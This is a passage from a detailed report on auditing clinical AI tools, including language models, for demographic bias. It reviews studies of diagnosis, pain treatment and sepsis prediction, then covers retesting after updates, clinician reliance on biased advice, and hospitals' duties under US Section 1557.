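In *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders*, McCalla, Li and colleagues (2026) looked at each model separately. They wrote 1,152 short cases and varied the patient's sex, race, age, income, English proficiency and place of residence. Half the cases described clear anorexia, and the other half were ambiguous. They tested a basic and an advanced model from each of five developers and asked for a single diagnosis for each case.

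In the clear cases, the models nearly always diagnosed anorexia, whoever the patient was. In the ambiguous cases, they diagnosed depression in 24.8% of White patients, 62% of Black patients and 71% of Latino patients. All ten models diagnosed depression more often in Black than in White patients. The odds ratio (the odds of the diagnosis in one group divided by the odds in the other) ranged from 2.69 for the basic Llama model to 11.72 for the advanced Mistral model.

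The estimated effects of race agree in direction, but nobody has tested whether they differ in size. The main statistical analysis let each language model have its own overall rate of diagnosis but assumed that race had the same effect in all of them. To test that assumption, the researchers would have to let the effect of race vary by model and check whether the analysis then fits the data better. The estimates range widely, from 2.69 to 11.72, but the lowest and highest of ten estimates would differ somewhat even if the true values were equal.

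The overall figures also combine strangely different results for men and women. In 720 attempts, none of the ten models diagnosed depression in a White woman. Given the overall figures, White men must therefore have received the diagnosis about half the time. A further analysis found that Black men had about half the odds of White men of receiving it (an odds ratio of 0.48). The overall excess among Black patients must then have come entirely from Black women, at least 74% of whom received the diagnosis. If the models share a bias, it is toward diagnosing depression more often in Black women than in White women, and less often in Black men than in White men.

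It is surprising that one word would take all ten models, built by five developers, from 0% to at least 74%. An accidental difference in the medical text between some groups could produce the same result. McCalla and colleagues state that the text was identical within every matched pair, and they have published the cases, so other researchers can check. Until someone does, or repeats the result with new cases, it is best to treat these odds ratios with caution.

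Sex had less consistent effects than race. Most of the models diagnosed anorexia more often in men than in women, but the basic Llama and Mistral models did the opposite. So even in the study with the most agreement about race, a hospital could not have used other models' results to predict which sex a given model would diagnose more often.

### Pain treatment: 24 configurations and no detected bias

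The pain audit by Young and Matthews, from November 2026, tested the most varied set of models. It covered 17 models in 24 configurations, because some models were tested with step-by-step reasoning on and off or at different numeric precisions. The models ranged from a Llama with three billion parameters, which runs on an ordinary workstation, to Beam, which has 501 billion and had been released only the month before. The panel also included GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and several versions of Qwen. All 24 configurations judged the six written cases, and 17 of them also judged the 50 Q-Pain cases. The audit analyzed 58,080 responses.

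None of the audit's 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. Six remained significant after correction within a single model configuration, and all six favored Black patients. DeepSeek with reasoning on offered an opioid to Black men 10.3 percentage points more often than to White men, and to Black women 10 points more often. The other four differences were higher pain ratings for Black patients from DeepSeek (with reasoning on and off), Beam and an OpenAI open-weight model. The largest difference in ratings was 0.17 points on the ten-point scale.

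All six appeared when the case stated the patient's race, and none when only a name suggested it. Models may answer more carefully when race is stated, but Young and Matthews did not test this. When race was stated, 15 of the 17 configurations rated Black patients' pain slightly higher than White patients', typically by 0.03 points. This looks like a shared tendency, but it is weaker evidence than 15 separate findings would be, because some configurations are the same model under different settings and models trained on similar text are likely to lean the same way.

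One apparent bias depended on a single name. A Gemma model seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than White men's. The audit used two names for White men on the six written cases, and the other groups' scores averaged 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. An auditor who had used only Greg Baker's name might have reported that the model underrates White men's pain.

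The null result is much firmer for pain ratings than for opioids. Every difference in pain ratings was smaller than one point. For opioids, the six written cases could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points. The Q-Pain cases could rule out smaller differences, but all the differences in opioid offers passed only with a margin of at least 16.3 points, and all those in high doses only with at least 15.7. With a five-point margin, only 118 of the 238 differences in high doses passed. A hospital that considers five points too much could not approve all of these models on this evidence.

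The study also leaves open whether the models differ in bias, because Young and Matthews tested for differences only between settings of the same model. The two extremes were DeepSeek with reasoning on, which had the 10.3-point gap, and the Gemma model, which offered opioids to all eight groups at the same rate. Even if Gemma's figure is treated as exact, comparing the two gives a z of only about 2.9, or a p-value of 0.003. The 17 configurations form 136 possible pairs, and correcting for the choice of the most extreme pair raises the p-value to about 0.4.

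Other studies have also found little bias. Cameron Young and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 and Gemini 40 real pain cases in every combination of race and sex, and found no effect on pain ratings or opioid recommendations. *Trustworthiness of LLMs in Grading and Demographic Fairness in Medical RAG* found that changing the patient's sex or ethnicity did not significantly affect the models' accuracy, which stayed between 69% and 71%.

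These results don't show that the models are fair on other tasks or for other patients. Young and Matthews cite a triage study in which psychiatric history, homelessness and substance use harmfully changed patients' priority, while race, language and insurance did not. Their own cases were short, whereas a real record contains many details besides race and sex that might influence a model.

### Bias and general prescribing

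The models in the pain audit disagreed much more about treatment than about patients. The small Llama recommended the high opioid dose for the White male reference patient in 93% of its responses, and Gemma recommended it in 6%. The difference has a z of about 18 even when each of the 50 cases is counted only once. The expert who wrote the cases chose the low dose in all of them, although a higher dose may sometimes be reasonable. The share of responses that matched the expert's choice ranged from 5% for the small Llama to 85% for DeepSeek with reasoning off.

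These are differences in general prescribing, and they don't show that any model is biased. A model that gives the high dose to nearly everyone may be dangerous, but it is dangerous to everyone. The same kind of disagreement appears in the other audits:

- For the dental X-rays with no stated identity, Gemini diagnosed an impacted tooth in 85.1% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 83.8%, but Claude in only 2.6%. Claude usually diagnosed deep decay instead. Dentists had marked an impacted tooth in only 36% of the images, so Gemini and GPT-5.4 must often have been wrong.
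- In the ambiguous eating-disorder cases, the share of depression diagnoses ranged from 24.6% to 62.2%. Both extremes were Llama models.
- In triage, the models chose the same urgency level as the hospital's staff in 35% to 44% of cases.

A model's family was a poor predictor of its answers. McCalla and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two models agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. The basic and advanced Mistral models scored 0.01, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek's reasoning model, which come from different developers, scored 0.84.

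Large differences in general prescribing are a good reason to test each model's medical quality before use, but a weaker reason to require a fairness audit of each one. Young and Matthews recommend testing each deployed configuration, but their strongest evidence is the variation between models in prescribing rather than in bias.

The two kinds of difference are hard to separate completely. A model that recommends treatment for nearly everyone has little room to show bias, and the size of the bias also depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose that in each of two models, men's odds of treatment are 1.5 times women's. If the first model recommends treatment for 50% of women, it does so for 60% of men, a gap of ten points. If the second recommends treatment for 5% of women, it does so for 7.3% of men, a gap of 2.3 points. The signed difference is about four times as large in the first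 model, even though the odds ratios are the same. Auditors comparing models should report both measures, along with each model's overall treatment rate.

Differences in how often models recommend treatment overall can also create inequality between hospitals, which only a comparison of hospitals would reveal. If a hospital with mostly poor patients uses a model that rarely recommends pain relief, and a wealthier hospital uses one that often does, poor patients will get less of it even though both models pass a fairness audit.

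### What the studies show together

The table lists the six main studies. The last column shows whether anyone tested for differences in bias between models, rather than differences in general behavior.

| Study | Design | Models | Size | Finding on bias | Test of differences in bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saravi and colleagues | X-rays with stated race and sex | 3 | 705 X-rays, 25,380 recommendations | Small effects, some specific to one model | Not by the authors; published figures show a difference for prognosis |
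| Xiao and colleagues | Exam questions with provocative backgrounds | 5, later 12 | 801 questions in six versions | Accuracy gaps of 11 to 29 points, later 3 to 19 | Not by the authors; published figures show a difference for race |
| Young and Matthews (triage) | Emergency records with sex and name swapped | 5 | 9,346 pairs, 374,275 answers in all | Flip rates of 9.9% to 43.8%; two models biased against women | Planned by the authors; published ratios show a difference |
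| Omar and colleagues | Emergency cases with 32 identities | 9 | 1,000 cases, over 1.7 million answers | More invasive care and psychiatric referral for some groups | Main finding covers the models together |
| McCalla and colleagues | Eating-disorder cases with six traits varied | 10 | 1,152 cases, 11,520 diagnoses | Same direction for race in all ten, odds ratios of 2.69 to 11.72 | No; main analysis assumed equal effects |
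| Young and Matthews (pain) | Pain cases with stated race and sex or names | 17, in 24 configurations | 56 cases, 58,080 responses | None of 1,386 differences survived correction | Only between settings of one model |

Together, these studies suggest that models share the direction of some biases but differ in their strength, so one model can pass an audit that another fails. In the triage audit, the 90% confidence interval for the net shift against women was about 3.8 to 5.0 points for DeepSeek and 1.1 to 2.3 points for Gemini. With a three-point equivalence margin, DeepSeek would fail and Gemini would pass. A general claim that language models are biased against women in triage would be right about the direction for both models, but a hospital could not use it to decide which one to reject. The claim would also be wrong about Nemotron, which slightly favored women.

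The evidence that models differ in bias is weaker than one would expect from the number of answers. Only three of the six studies found reliable differences between models, and one of those three used questions designed to provoke errors. The pain audit found no bias that needed explaining. Models may well differ in bias on some clinical tasks and hardly at all on others.

Reviews of the field are more alarming. Suenghataiphorn and colleagues' review of 38 studies describes bias as pervasive, and Young and Matthews report that a 2026 review of 92 studies does too. They also cite a review of 24 studies, in which 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias reported it (93.7%) and 10 of the 11 that tested for racial bias reported it (90.9%).

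Counting studies in this way exaggerates the problem. A study usually counts as having found bias if any of its comparisons is significant, and without correction for multiple comparisons, even a fair model will often show a significant difference by chance. Publication bias probably adds to this, since a finding of bias is easier to publish than a null result. A 1% difference also counts the same as a 30% difference. A review could avoid much of this by collecting the size of every difference, including the nonsignificant ones, and estimating the average difference and how much the differences vary between models.

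The other limitation is that much of the evidence for pervasive bias comes from older models. Early research with the Q-Pain cases found that GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated patients differently by race and sex, whereas the 2025 and 2026 pain audits of newer models found no disadvantage by race or sex. The eating-disorder study tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Haiku, among others, but not the GPT-5 models, which were already available. Newer models may be fairer, but the studies also used different cases, prompts and statistics, so they can't show how much of the change is due to better models. Researchers can't always repeat an old audit, either. When McCalla and colleagues wanted to run a final check on the temperature setting, Anthropic had already withdrawn both Claude models they had tested.

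## Whether an audit result holds after updates, under new settings and in patient care

An audit describes a model as it was when tested. The vendor may later withdraw that model, or change it and keep the name. Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) describe such a change in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*. In 2023 they asked ChatGPT repeatedly about a patient with possible heart trouble, and the advice always had the same meaning. When they repeated the prompts in May 2024, ChatGPT sometimes suggested a stress test within two or three days instead of the correct answer, which was to send the patient to the emergency department.

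### What can change under one product name

A hospital may think of its tool as one model, but at least six things can change while the product name stays the same:

- the weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A vendor replaces them in an update, and a hospital changes them if it fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own data).
- the numeric precision, or how many bits the computer uses to store each weight. A model the size of Qwen3-235B needs about 470 gigabytes for its weights at 16 bits and about 118 at 4 bits, so a hospital with its own server has good reason to use fewer.
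- the reasoning mode, which determines whether the model works through a case step by step before answering
- the prompt, with any guideline summary or worked examples in it
- the documents that the tool retrieves to help it answer
- the format of the record, such as the template for notes

Hospitals don't always know when a vendor has changed a model or the setup that runs it. Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that vendors update hosted models without changing the name, and they could not confirm the identity of the two Claude models in their study. When they sent 400 requests to another hosted model, the service returned 48 different "system fingerprints", codes that identify the setup behind an answer. Most of these probably didn't indicate a new model, but a customer can't tell which ones matter.

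Changes to the record are easier to see but still easy to overlook. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) compares clinicians and language models on cases with altered wording. Changing the patient's gender or the writing style affected the models' treatment recommendations more than the clinicians'. But the clinicians did react to AI-generated text, recommending self-care more often and referrals less often. Installing an AI note-taker may therefore affect both a hospital's decision-support tool and its doctors.

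### Precision, fine-tuning and missing information

*mFARM* (Adappanavar et al., 2025) measured how some of these changes affect fairness. It used real hospital records to test four small open models on two yes-or-no questions: whether an emergency patient needed immediate care (1,020 test cases) and whether an inpatient should receive opioids (273 cases). Each case had 13 versions, one without race or sex and 12 with different combinations of the two.

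Their fairness score runs from 0 to 1 and combines five measurements of the probability that the model assigns to "yes":

- whether the average is higher or lower for some groups
- whether some groups' answers move further than others' from the version without an identity
- whether the answers vary more within some groups
- whether the overall distribution has a different shape
- whether the shifts grow as the model becomes more confident

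A model starts with a score of 1 on each measurement and loses points for every statistically significant difference, in proportion to the size of the difference. The overall score is the geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five scores), so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. On the emergency task, Qwen 2.5 scored 0.63, 0.73, 1, 1 and 0.36, which gave it an overall score of 0.69. The ordinary average of those scores is 0.74.

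The table shows the overall scores on the emergency task. The last two columns are for models at 16 bits.

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | After fine-tuning | Only complaint and age given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| BioLlama 3 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| BioMistral | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.29 |

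(One of the paper's tables gives Mistral's first score as 0.716, but only 0.916 fits the combined score for fairness and accuracy printed beside it.)

Fine-tuning made all four models more accurate, but its effect on fairness varied. It raised BioMistral's fairness score by 0.25 and lowered Mistral's by 0.24.

Adappanavar and colleagues conclude that lower precision does not harm fairness and often improves it. Compared with 16 bits, all eight scores across both tasks were higher at 8 bits, while at 4 bits six were higher and two were lower. But the ranking changed, with BioLlama falling from second place to last on the emergency task. A hospital that chose BioLlama over Qwen because of the 16-bit scores, then ran it at 4 bits to save memory, would have had the less fair model by this measure.

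The scoring rule could explain some of the improvement. It doesn't penalize differences that aren't statistically significant, so extra noise in the answers can raise a model's score by hiding real differences. The tables also give no margins of error, and before fine-tuning, three of the four models were right only about half the time on the emergency task, no better than guessing. The results are a good reason to test at the precision the hospital will use, but they don't show whether larger models would react the same way.

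Missing information had a much larger effect. When the models received only the patient's main complaint and age, all eight scores across the two tasks fell, and none was above 0.33. With so few clinical facts, the stated race and sex probably had more influence on the answer. A tool that passes an audit on full hospital notes could therefore fail at a triage desk, where the record may be a single line.

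### An old bias test on newer models

*Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined whether newer models still have older models' biases. It repeated an earlier test of GPT-4 on two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. In this test, a model makes up patients with a given illness, and researchers compare the patients' race and sex with US statistics. The two models wrote 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions.

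| | GPT-4 | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions with a racial group's share wrong by over 20 points | 12 of 18 | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Conditions with a sex's share wrong by over 20 points | 12 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 12 of 18 |
| Median excess of Black patients | 15 points | 44 points | 31 points |

The reasoning models did no better than GPT-4 overall. They may have done worse on race, but the GPT-4 figures come from the original study, whose prompts were not identical, and a difference of two or four conditions out of 18 is weak evidence.

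The test also measures something quite far from patient care, and Docking and colleagues did not test treatment decisions. In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning included which groups a disease was more common in, but no figures. A model asked for one patient at a time may pick the most typical patient every time and still give good advice about a real patient who is not typical. The results show that a hospital shouldn't assume a more capable model is fairer, but they don't show that these models would treat anyone worse.

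### The bare model and the installed tool

In most published audits, researchers send their own prompt to a bare model and read the answer. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that their audit also worked this way, with no document retrieval, no guidelines supplied with the question, no layer of safety rules and no checks on orders. An installed tool usually has at least some of these.

Any of these parts can remove a bias or introduce one. If a bare model suggests high opioid doses more often for men than for women, a safety rule that caps the dose for everyone could remove the difference. But a bare model that does not use race may start to use it if the tool retrieves an old guideline containing the race-adjusted kidney equation.

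Some installed tools also work in several steps, so a difference in an early step can affect later ones. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' simulated visits, the model ordered tests before deciding whether to admit the patient. If a patient's identity changes which tests the model orders, it will base the admission decision on different results. An audit that collects only one answer per case would miss this effect.

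A test of the model alone is still useful because every hospital that uses the model can consult the results and look for the same failures in its own tool. But only a test of the installed tool covers the prompt, documents and records that will shape the advice for a particular hospital's patients.

### One sepsis model at many hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model shows that a test result from one place may not hold in another. The model is a conventional risk score, but language models also face the problems of different patients and missing data. Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version. The AUC is the probability that a patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance. In 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reported an AUC of 0.63 at the University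 of Michigan's hospital. In that test, mentioned earlier, the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases even though it raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations.

Much of the gap came from the definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to the government's and excluded the model's scores from after a clinician had intervened.

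The Epic sepsis model's performance also varied with the patients a hospital treated. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals with more than 800,000 patient encounters. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, perhaps because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024), which tested the model in two county emergency departments, is one of several studies with poor results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in external tests.

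Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 organizations were still using the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the new version on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it.

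| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that were sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new version performed better than the old one at every site, but its performance still varied widely. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. Any gap in sensitivity between patient groups also depends on the threshold, so a fairness result from Emory might not hold in Michigan even if the two had identical patients.

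The last row of the table shows how missing data can hide unfairness. The model is unreliable during a patient's first hour until a blood count is available, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. If one group waits longer for blood tests, the tool helps that group less, and an audit limited to patients with usable scores will not show it. The researchers' definition of sepsis also required orders for a culture and antibiotics, so patients whose sepsis nobody treated didn't count as cases. If this happens more often in one group, the tool will look better for that group than it is.

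### Silent running

In silent running, a tool processes real patients' records and the hospital saves its output without showing it to clinicians, so the output doesn't affect care. The hospital can later compare the output with what happened to the patients. The test also uses the hospital's own notes, which contain clues to identity that vignettes lack. Bellibatlu and colleagues give ZIP codes and documentation style as examples.

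Silent running also keeps the tool from influencing the outcomes used to judge it. Clinicians who see sepsis alerts may order more cultures and antibiotics for the flagged patients. If the definition of sepsis depends on those orders, the alerts will seem more accurate than they are. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their study, although sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care, so the new version raised the alerts while the old one ran silently. The best time for a silent run is therefore before a hospital starts to rely on a tool.

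If the tool is a language model, the auditor can also use the notes from the silent run for a counterfactual audit. The auditor can write any patient identity into any note, so this works even if the hospital sees few patients from a particular group.

Clinicians don't see the tool's advice during a silent run, so the run can't show how they will respond to it. The tool may also flag a dangerous condition that staff have missed, which raises an ethical problem. The hospital should decide before the run whether anyone will check the output for such cases.

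### Small groups of patients

Equal performance is hard to establish for small groups, even in a large study. Wong and colleagues found that the sepsis model's accuracy in each group closely followed how common sepsis was in that group, and that age, sex, race and ethnicity made no major difference beyond this. But MetroHealth, with 103,818 encounters in just over a year, recorded 1,129 sepsis cases in White patients, 560 in Black patients and only 30 in Asian patients. If the tool detects 60% of the cases in each group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 3 percentage points either way for White patients, 4 for Black patients and 18 for Asian patients.

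Suppose a regulator wants evidence that sensitivity for Asian patients is within ten points of sensitivity for White patients. If it is really 60% for both groups, the number of Asian cases n that gives the tool an 80% chance of passing satisfies:

2.93 × √(0.24/n + 0.24/1,129) = 0.10

The 0.24 is 0.6 × 0.4, and 2.93 is the sum of 1.645 for the 90% interval and 1.28 for the 80% chance of passing. The equation gives about 250 cases, which would take MetroHealth more than eight years to collect. All four health systems together had only 198.

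Hospitals can pool their data, but each of these systems had its own fine-tuned version and threshold, so the combined figure would not describe any one configuration. Merging the small groups doesn't help much either, because a tool could serve one group badly without much effect on the average. The study's "other" category, for example, combined Native American, Middle Eastern, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients. It would be more honest to report equal performance as "not established" for such a group, and rely on counterfactual tests until more data are available, than to record a pass.

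### When to repeat the audit

Without a rule on retesting, a vendor could replace a model the day after it passed its audit. But if every small change required a full audit, hospitals would put off useful updates, including those that make a tool fairer. Regulators have their own rules on updates, but a hospital still needs its own list of changes that require retesting. A reasonable list would separate changes that need a full audit from those that need only a short test.

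| Change | Test | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including fine-tuning | Full | Fairness can move in either direction |
| New precision, reasoning mode or temperature | Full | Models' fairness rankings can change |
| New clinical task, department or patient population | Full | The earlier cases may not be relevant |
| Less patient information in the input | Full | Identity may have more influence |
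| Prompt rewritten to change the advice | Full | The tool now has a different policy |
| Minor correction to the prompt | Short | Probably little effect, but worth checking |
| New reference documents | Short, on the conditions they cover | Old or biased guidance may enter |
| New note template or AI note-taker | Short, in the new format | Style can affect the answers |
| Vendor can't confirm that the model is unchanged | Short, every month | Silent updates are possible |
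| Sudden change in patients, or complaints from staff | Short, plus a check of recent accuracy by group | The tool may no longer suit its patients |

For a full audit, the hospital would test enough cases to apply its equivalence margin and check performance on real records where it can. For a short test, it would save about 100 cases from the full audit, run each several times and compare the tool's recommendations with its earlier ones. This would show whether the tool still behaves as it did, and a clear change would lead to a full audit. A hundred cases are too few to certify fairness, since simulated audits of that size detected a ten-point shift less than half the time. If a hospital runs its own model with software that makes answers repeatable, it can compare the old and new answers word for word.

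The last trigger in the table has a precedent. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* reports that the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020, within about a month of its first COVID-19 hospitalization, because nurses complained of too many alerts. But nurses are unlikely to notice that a tool has started missing more cases in one group than in another, so a hospital should also repeat the full audit on a fixed schedule, perhaps every year, even if nothing appears to have changed.

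### How clinicians respond to biased advice

Patients receive a clinician's decision, which may differ from the tool's advice. Suppose a clinician adopts the tool's answer in a share c of cases and otherwise decides alone. If c is the same for every group and doesn't depend on the case, then:

disparity in care = (1 − c) × clinicians' own disparity + c × tool's disparity

If clinicians working without the tool would treat everyone equally and the tool has a ten-point disparity, patients experience a two-point disparity when c is 20% and an eight-point disparity when c is 80%. If the clinicians' own disparity is larger than the tool's and in the same direction, using the tool reduces the disparity patients experience.

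Experiments show that clinicians follow biased advice. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) asked 438 clinicians and 516 other people to respond to eight calls to a fictional crisis hotline. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency, and participants could send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion. Some participants had no AI advice, while others saw either a recommendation ("call for police help") or only a flag for risk of violence. The advice came from either an unbiased model or one the researchers had trained to suggest the police much more often for Black or Muslim men.

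The table shows how the man's identity affected the clinicians' odds of calling the police. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

| AI advice | Black compared with White | Muslim compared with religion not mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 |

Only the two ratios for biased recommendations differ significantly from 1. People without medical training reacted similarly, with ratios of 1.55 and 1.72, so clinical expertise offered little protection. A direct comparison of the biased and unbiased recommendations, based on the published intervals, gives a z of about 2.8 for race among clinicians.

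Adam and colleagues conclude that flags let people keep their own unbiased judgment. Clinicians were less likely to follow the biased model when it only raised a flag (z ≈ 3.8), but the racial gap was not reliably smaller with biased flags than with biased recommendations (z ≈ 1.2). Flags may therefore help without solving the problem. The experiment also used a deliberately strong bias, and a smaller one would presumably have had less effect.

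*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether clinicians will spot a biased tool if it explains itself. In the study, 457 hospital clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing failure. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. An ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. One of the biased models predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

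Half the clinicians also saw an explanation, in which colors on the X-ray marked the areas that had influenced the model. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the colors for the age-biased model highlighted bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia. Even with explanations, accuracy fell by 9.1 points when the models were biased. The explanations appeared to reduce the loss by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat, but probably not enough to undo it.

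Experience helped more in a mammogram study that *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists saw suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were always correct, which may have encouraged the radiologists to trust the rest. Clinicians could come to trust a biased tool in the same way if it works well for most patients and fails mainly for one group.

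Trials with language models show a similar effect. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians could ignore ChatGPT's suggestions, which for one group contained deliberate errors in three of six cases. That group's accuracy averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the group that got error-free suggestions, according to the newsletter AI-Rx. If the two groups did equally well on the other three cases, the errors lowered accuracy by about 23 points in the cases where they occurred. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggestions improved less experienced physicians' diagnoses, but that biased responses removed much of the benefit.

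The formula for the disparity in care assumes that clinicians follow a tool equally often for all patients. If they don't, even a fair tool could create a disparity. The trial by Goh and colleagues offers some evidence on whether they do. Fifty physicians watched an actor describe chest pain, answered four questions and could change their answers after seeing GPT-4's advice. The actor was a White man for half the physicians and a Black woman for the rest. Accuracy rose by similar amounts, from 47% to 65% for the man and from 63% to 80% for the woman. But with one case and 25 physicians in each group, the trial could have missed a fairly large difference. GPT-4's advice also didn't vary with the patient's identity, so the trial didn't test how physicians respond to biased advice.

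A tool's design affects how much clinicians rely on it. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI's suggestion when they saw it before forming their own view. AI Consult waits until the clinician has filled in a field, which may reduce this effect. If a hospital switches from flags to recommendations, or shows the advice earlier, it should test how clinicians respond, even if the model hasn't changed.

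Bias can also reach patients through the wording of an answer, even when the recommended treatment is the same for everyone. Purkayastha and colleagues warn that a stereotyped remark in the model's explanation can influence how a clinician interprets the case, what they record and what they ask next. If the clinician copies the remark into the patient's notes, it will reach later clinicians and any language model that uses those notes.

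## What existing law requires of developers and hospitals

No law in the United States, the European Union or Great Britain yet requires hospitals to audit each model for fairness and withhold any that fail. Existing rules cover parts of that requirement. Some forbid hospitals from discriminating, others require developers to prove that a product works, and one US rule that expires this month requires developers to disclose what they know about bias.

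### The civil rights duty on US hospitals

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the US health care law of 2010, bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. Nearly every hospital receives some through Medicare or Medicaid. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a regulation, 45 CFR 92.210, that applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools". The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Ensuring Nondiscrimination Through the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies* (2025), a letter to hospitals and insurers, explains the regulation. These tools include anything, automated or not, that a hospital uses to support clinical decisions, such as a paper flowchart or a language model.

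Since July 2024, the regulation has prohibited hospitals from discriminating through their use of a tool. Since May 2025, it has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, sex or another protected trait, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools. These duties also apply to insurers, but usually not to companies that only sell software to hospitals or insurers.

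The letter suggests that hospitals identify risky tools by reading the office's discussion of known problems, looking up published studies, consulting registries of AI tools or asking vendors which inputs their products use. None of these steps is compulsory, so a hospital could rely partly on general fairness claims, at least if it had no reason to think its own model was worse than others.

When judging whether a hospital's efforts were reasonable, the office considers the hospital's size and resources, what was known about the tool at the time, what the developer disclosed and whether the hospital has a process for evaluating tools. It also considers whether the hospital used the tool as the developer intended or customized it. A large university hospital that writes its own prompt for a commercial model can therefore expect closer scrutiny than a rural clinic that uses a product unchanged.

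The letter comes closest to a per-model audit in an example of a hospital policy. The policy could have staff run a counterfactual audit before a tool goes into use, testing whether its output changes with the patient's race, sex or other protected trait. But the letter presents this as one option and sets no minimum number of cases, equivalence margin or requirement that a tool pass.

A hospital may keep using a tool with a known bias if it takes reasonable steps to reduce the risk. In the letter's example, a hospital could replace the race-adjusted kidney equation, or keep it and make sure that Black patients do not lose referrals or places on the transplant list as a result. The letter's other options include letting staff override the tool, auditing it in real use and telling patients about it.

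### Whether a language model has race as an input

The duties to identify and reduce risk apply to tools with "input variables or factors" that measure a protected trait. This wording suits a conventional risk score because its developer can list the inputs. But a language model receives a whole note, which may or may not mention the patient's race.

On a narrow reading, an input variable is a field that the developer chose to include, such as a box for race. A sentence in a note would not count, and a model that read "the patient is a Black man" would not have measured anything. On a broad reading, the note is the input and everything in it is a factor. The audits described earlier lend some support to the broad reading, since a few models changed their answers when only the stated race changed.

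One of the letter's examples also supports the broad reading. Pulse oximeters do not take race as an input, yet the office names them as a tool whose racial bias a hospital may have to address.

The dispute may matter less than it seems, because the duties also cover age and sex, which appear in almost every clinical note and among the inputs of most risk scores. Once a tool is covered, the regulation requires the hospital to reduce the risk of discrimination from its use, and does not limit this duty to the traits used as inputs. On that reading, the risk score that predicted cost would have been covered even without race as an input, because it used age and sex.

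The duties to identify and reduce risk might not apply to a tool that removes age, sex and race from the note before passing it to the model, but the general ban on discrimination still would. The letter does not mention free text, so a cautious hospital should treat a language model as covered.

### How the government and patients can enforce Section 1557

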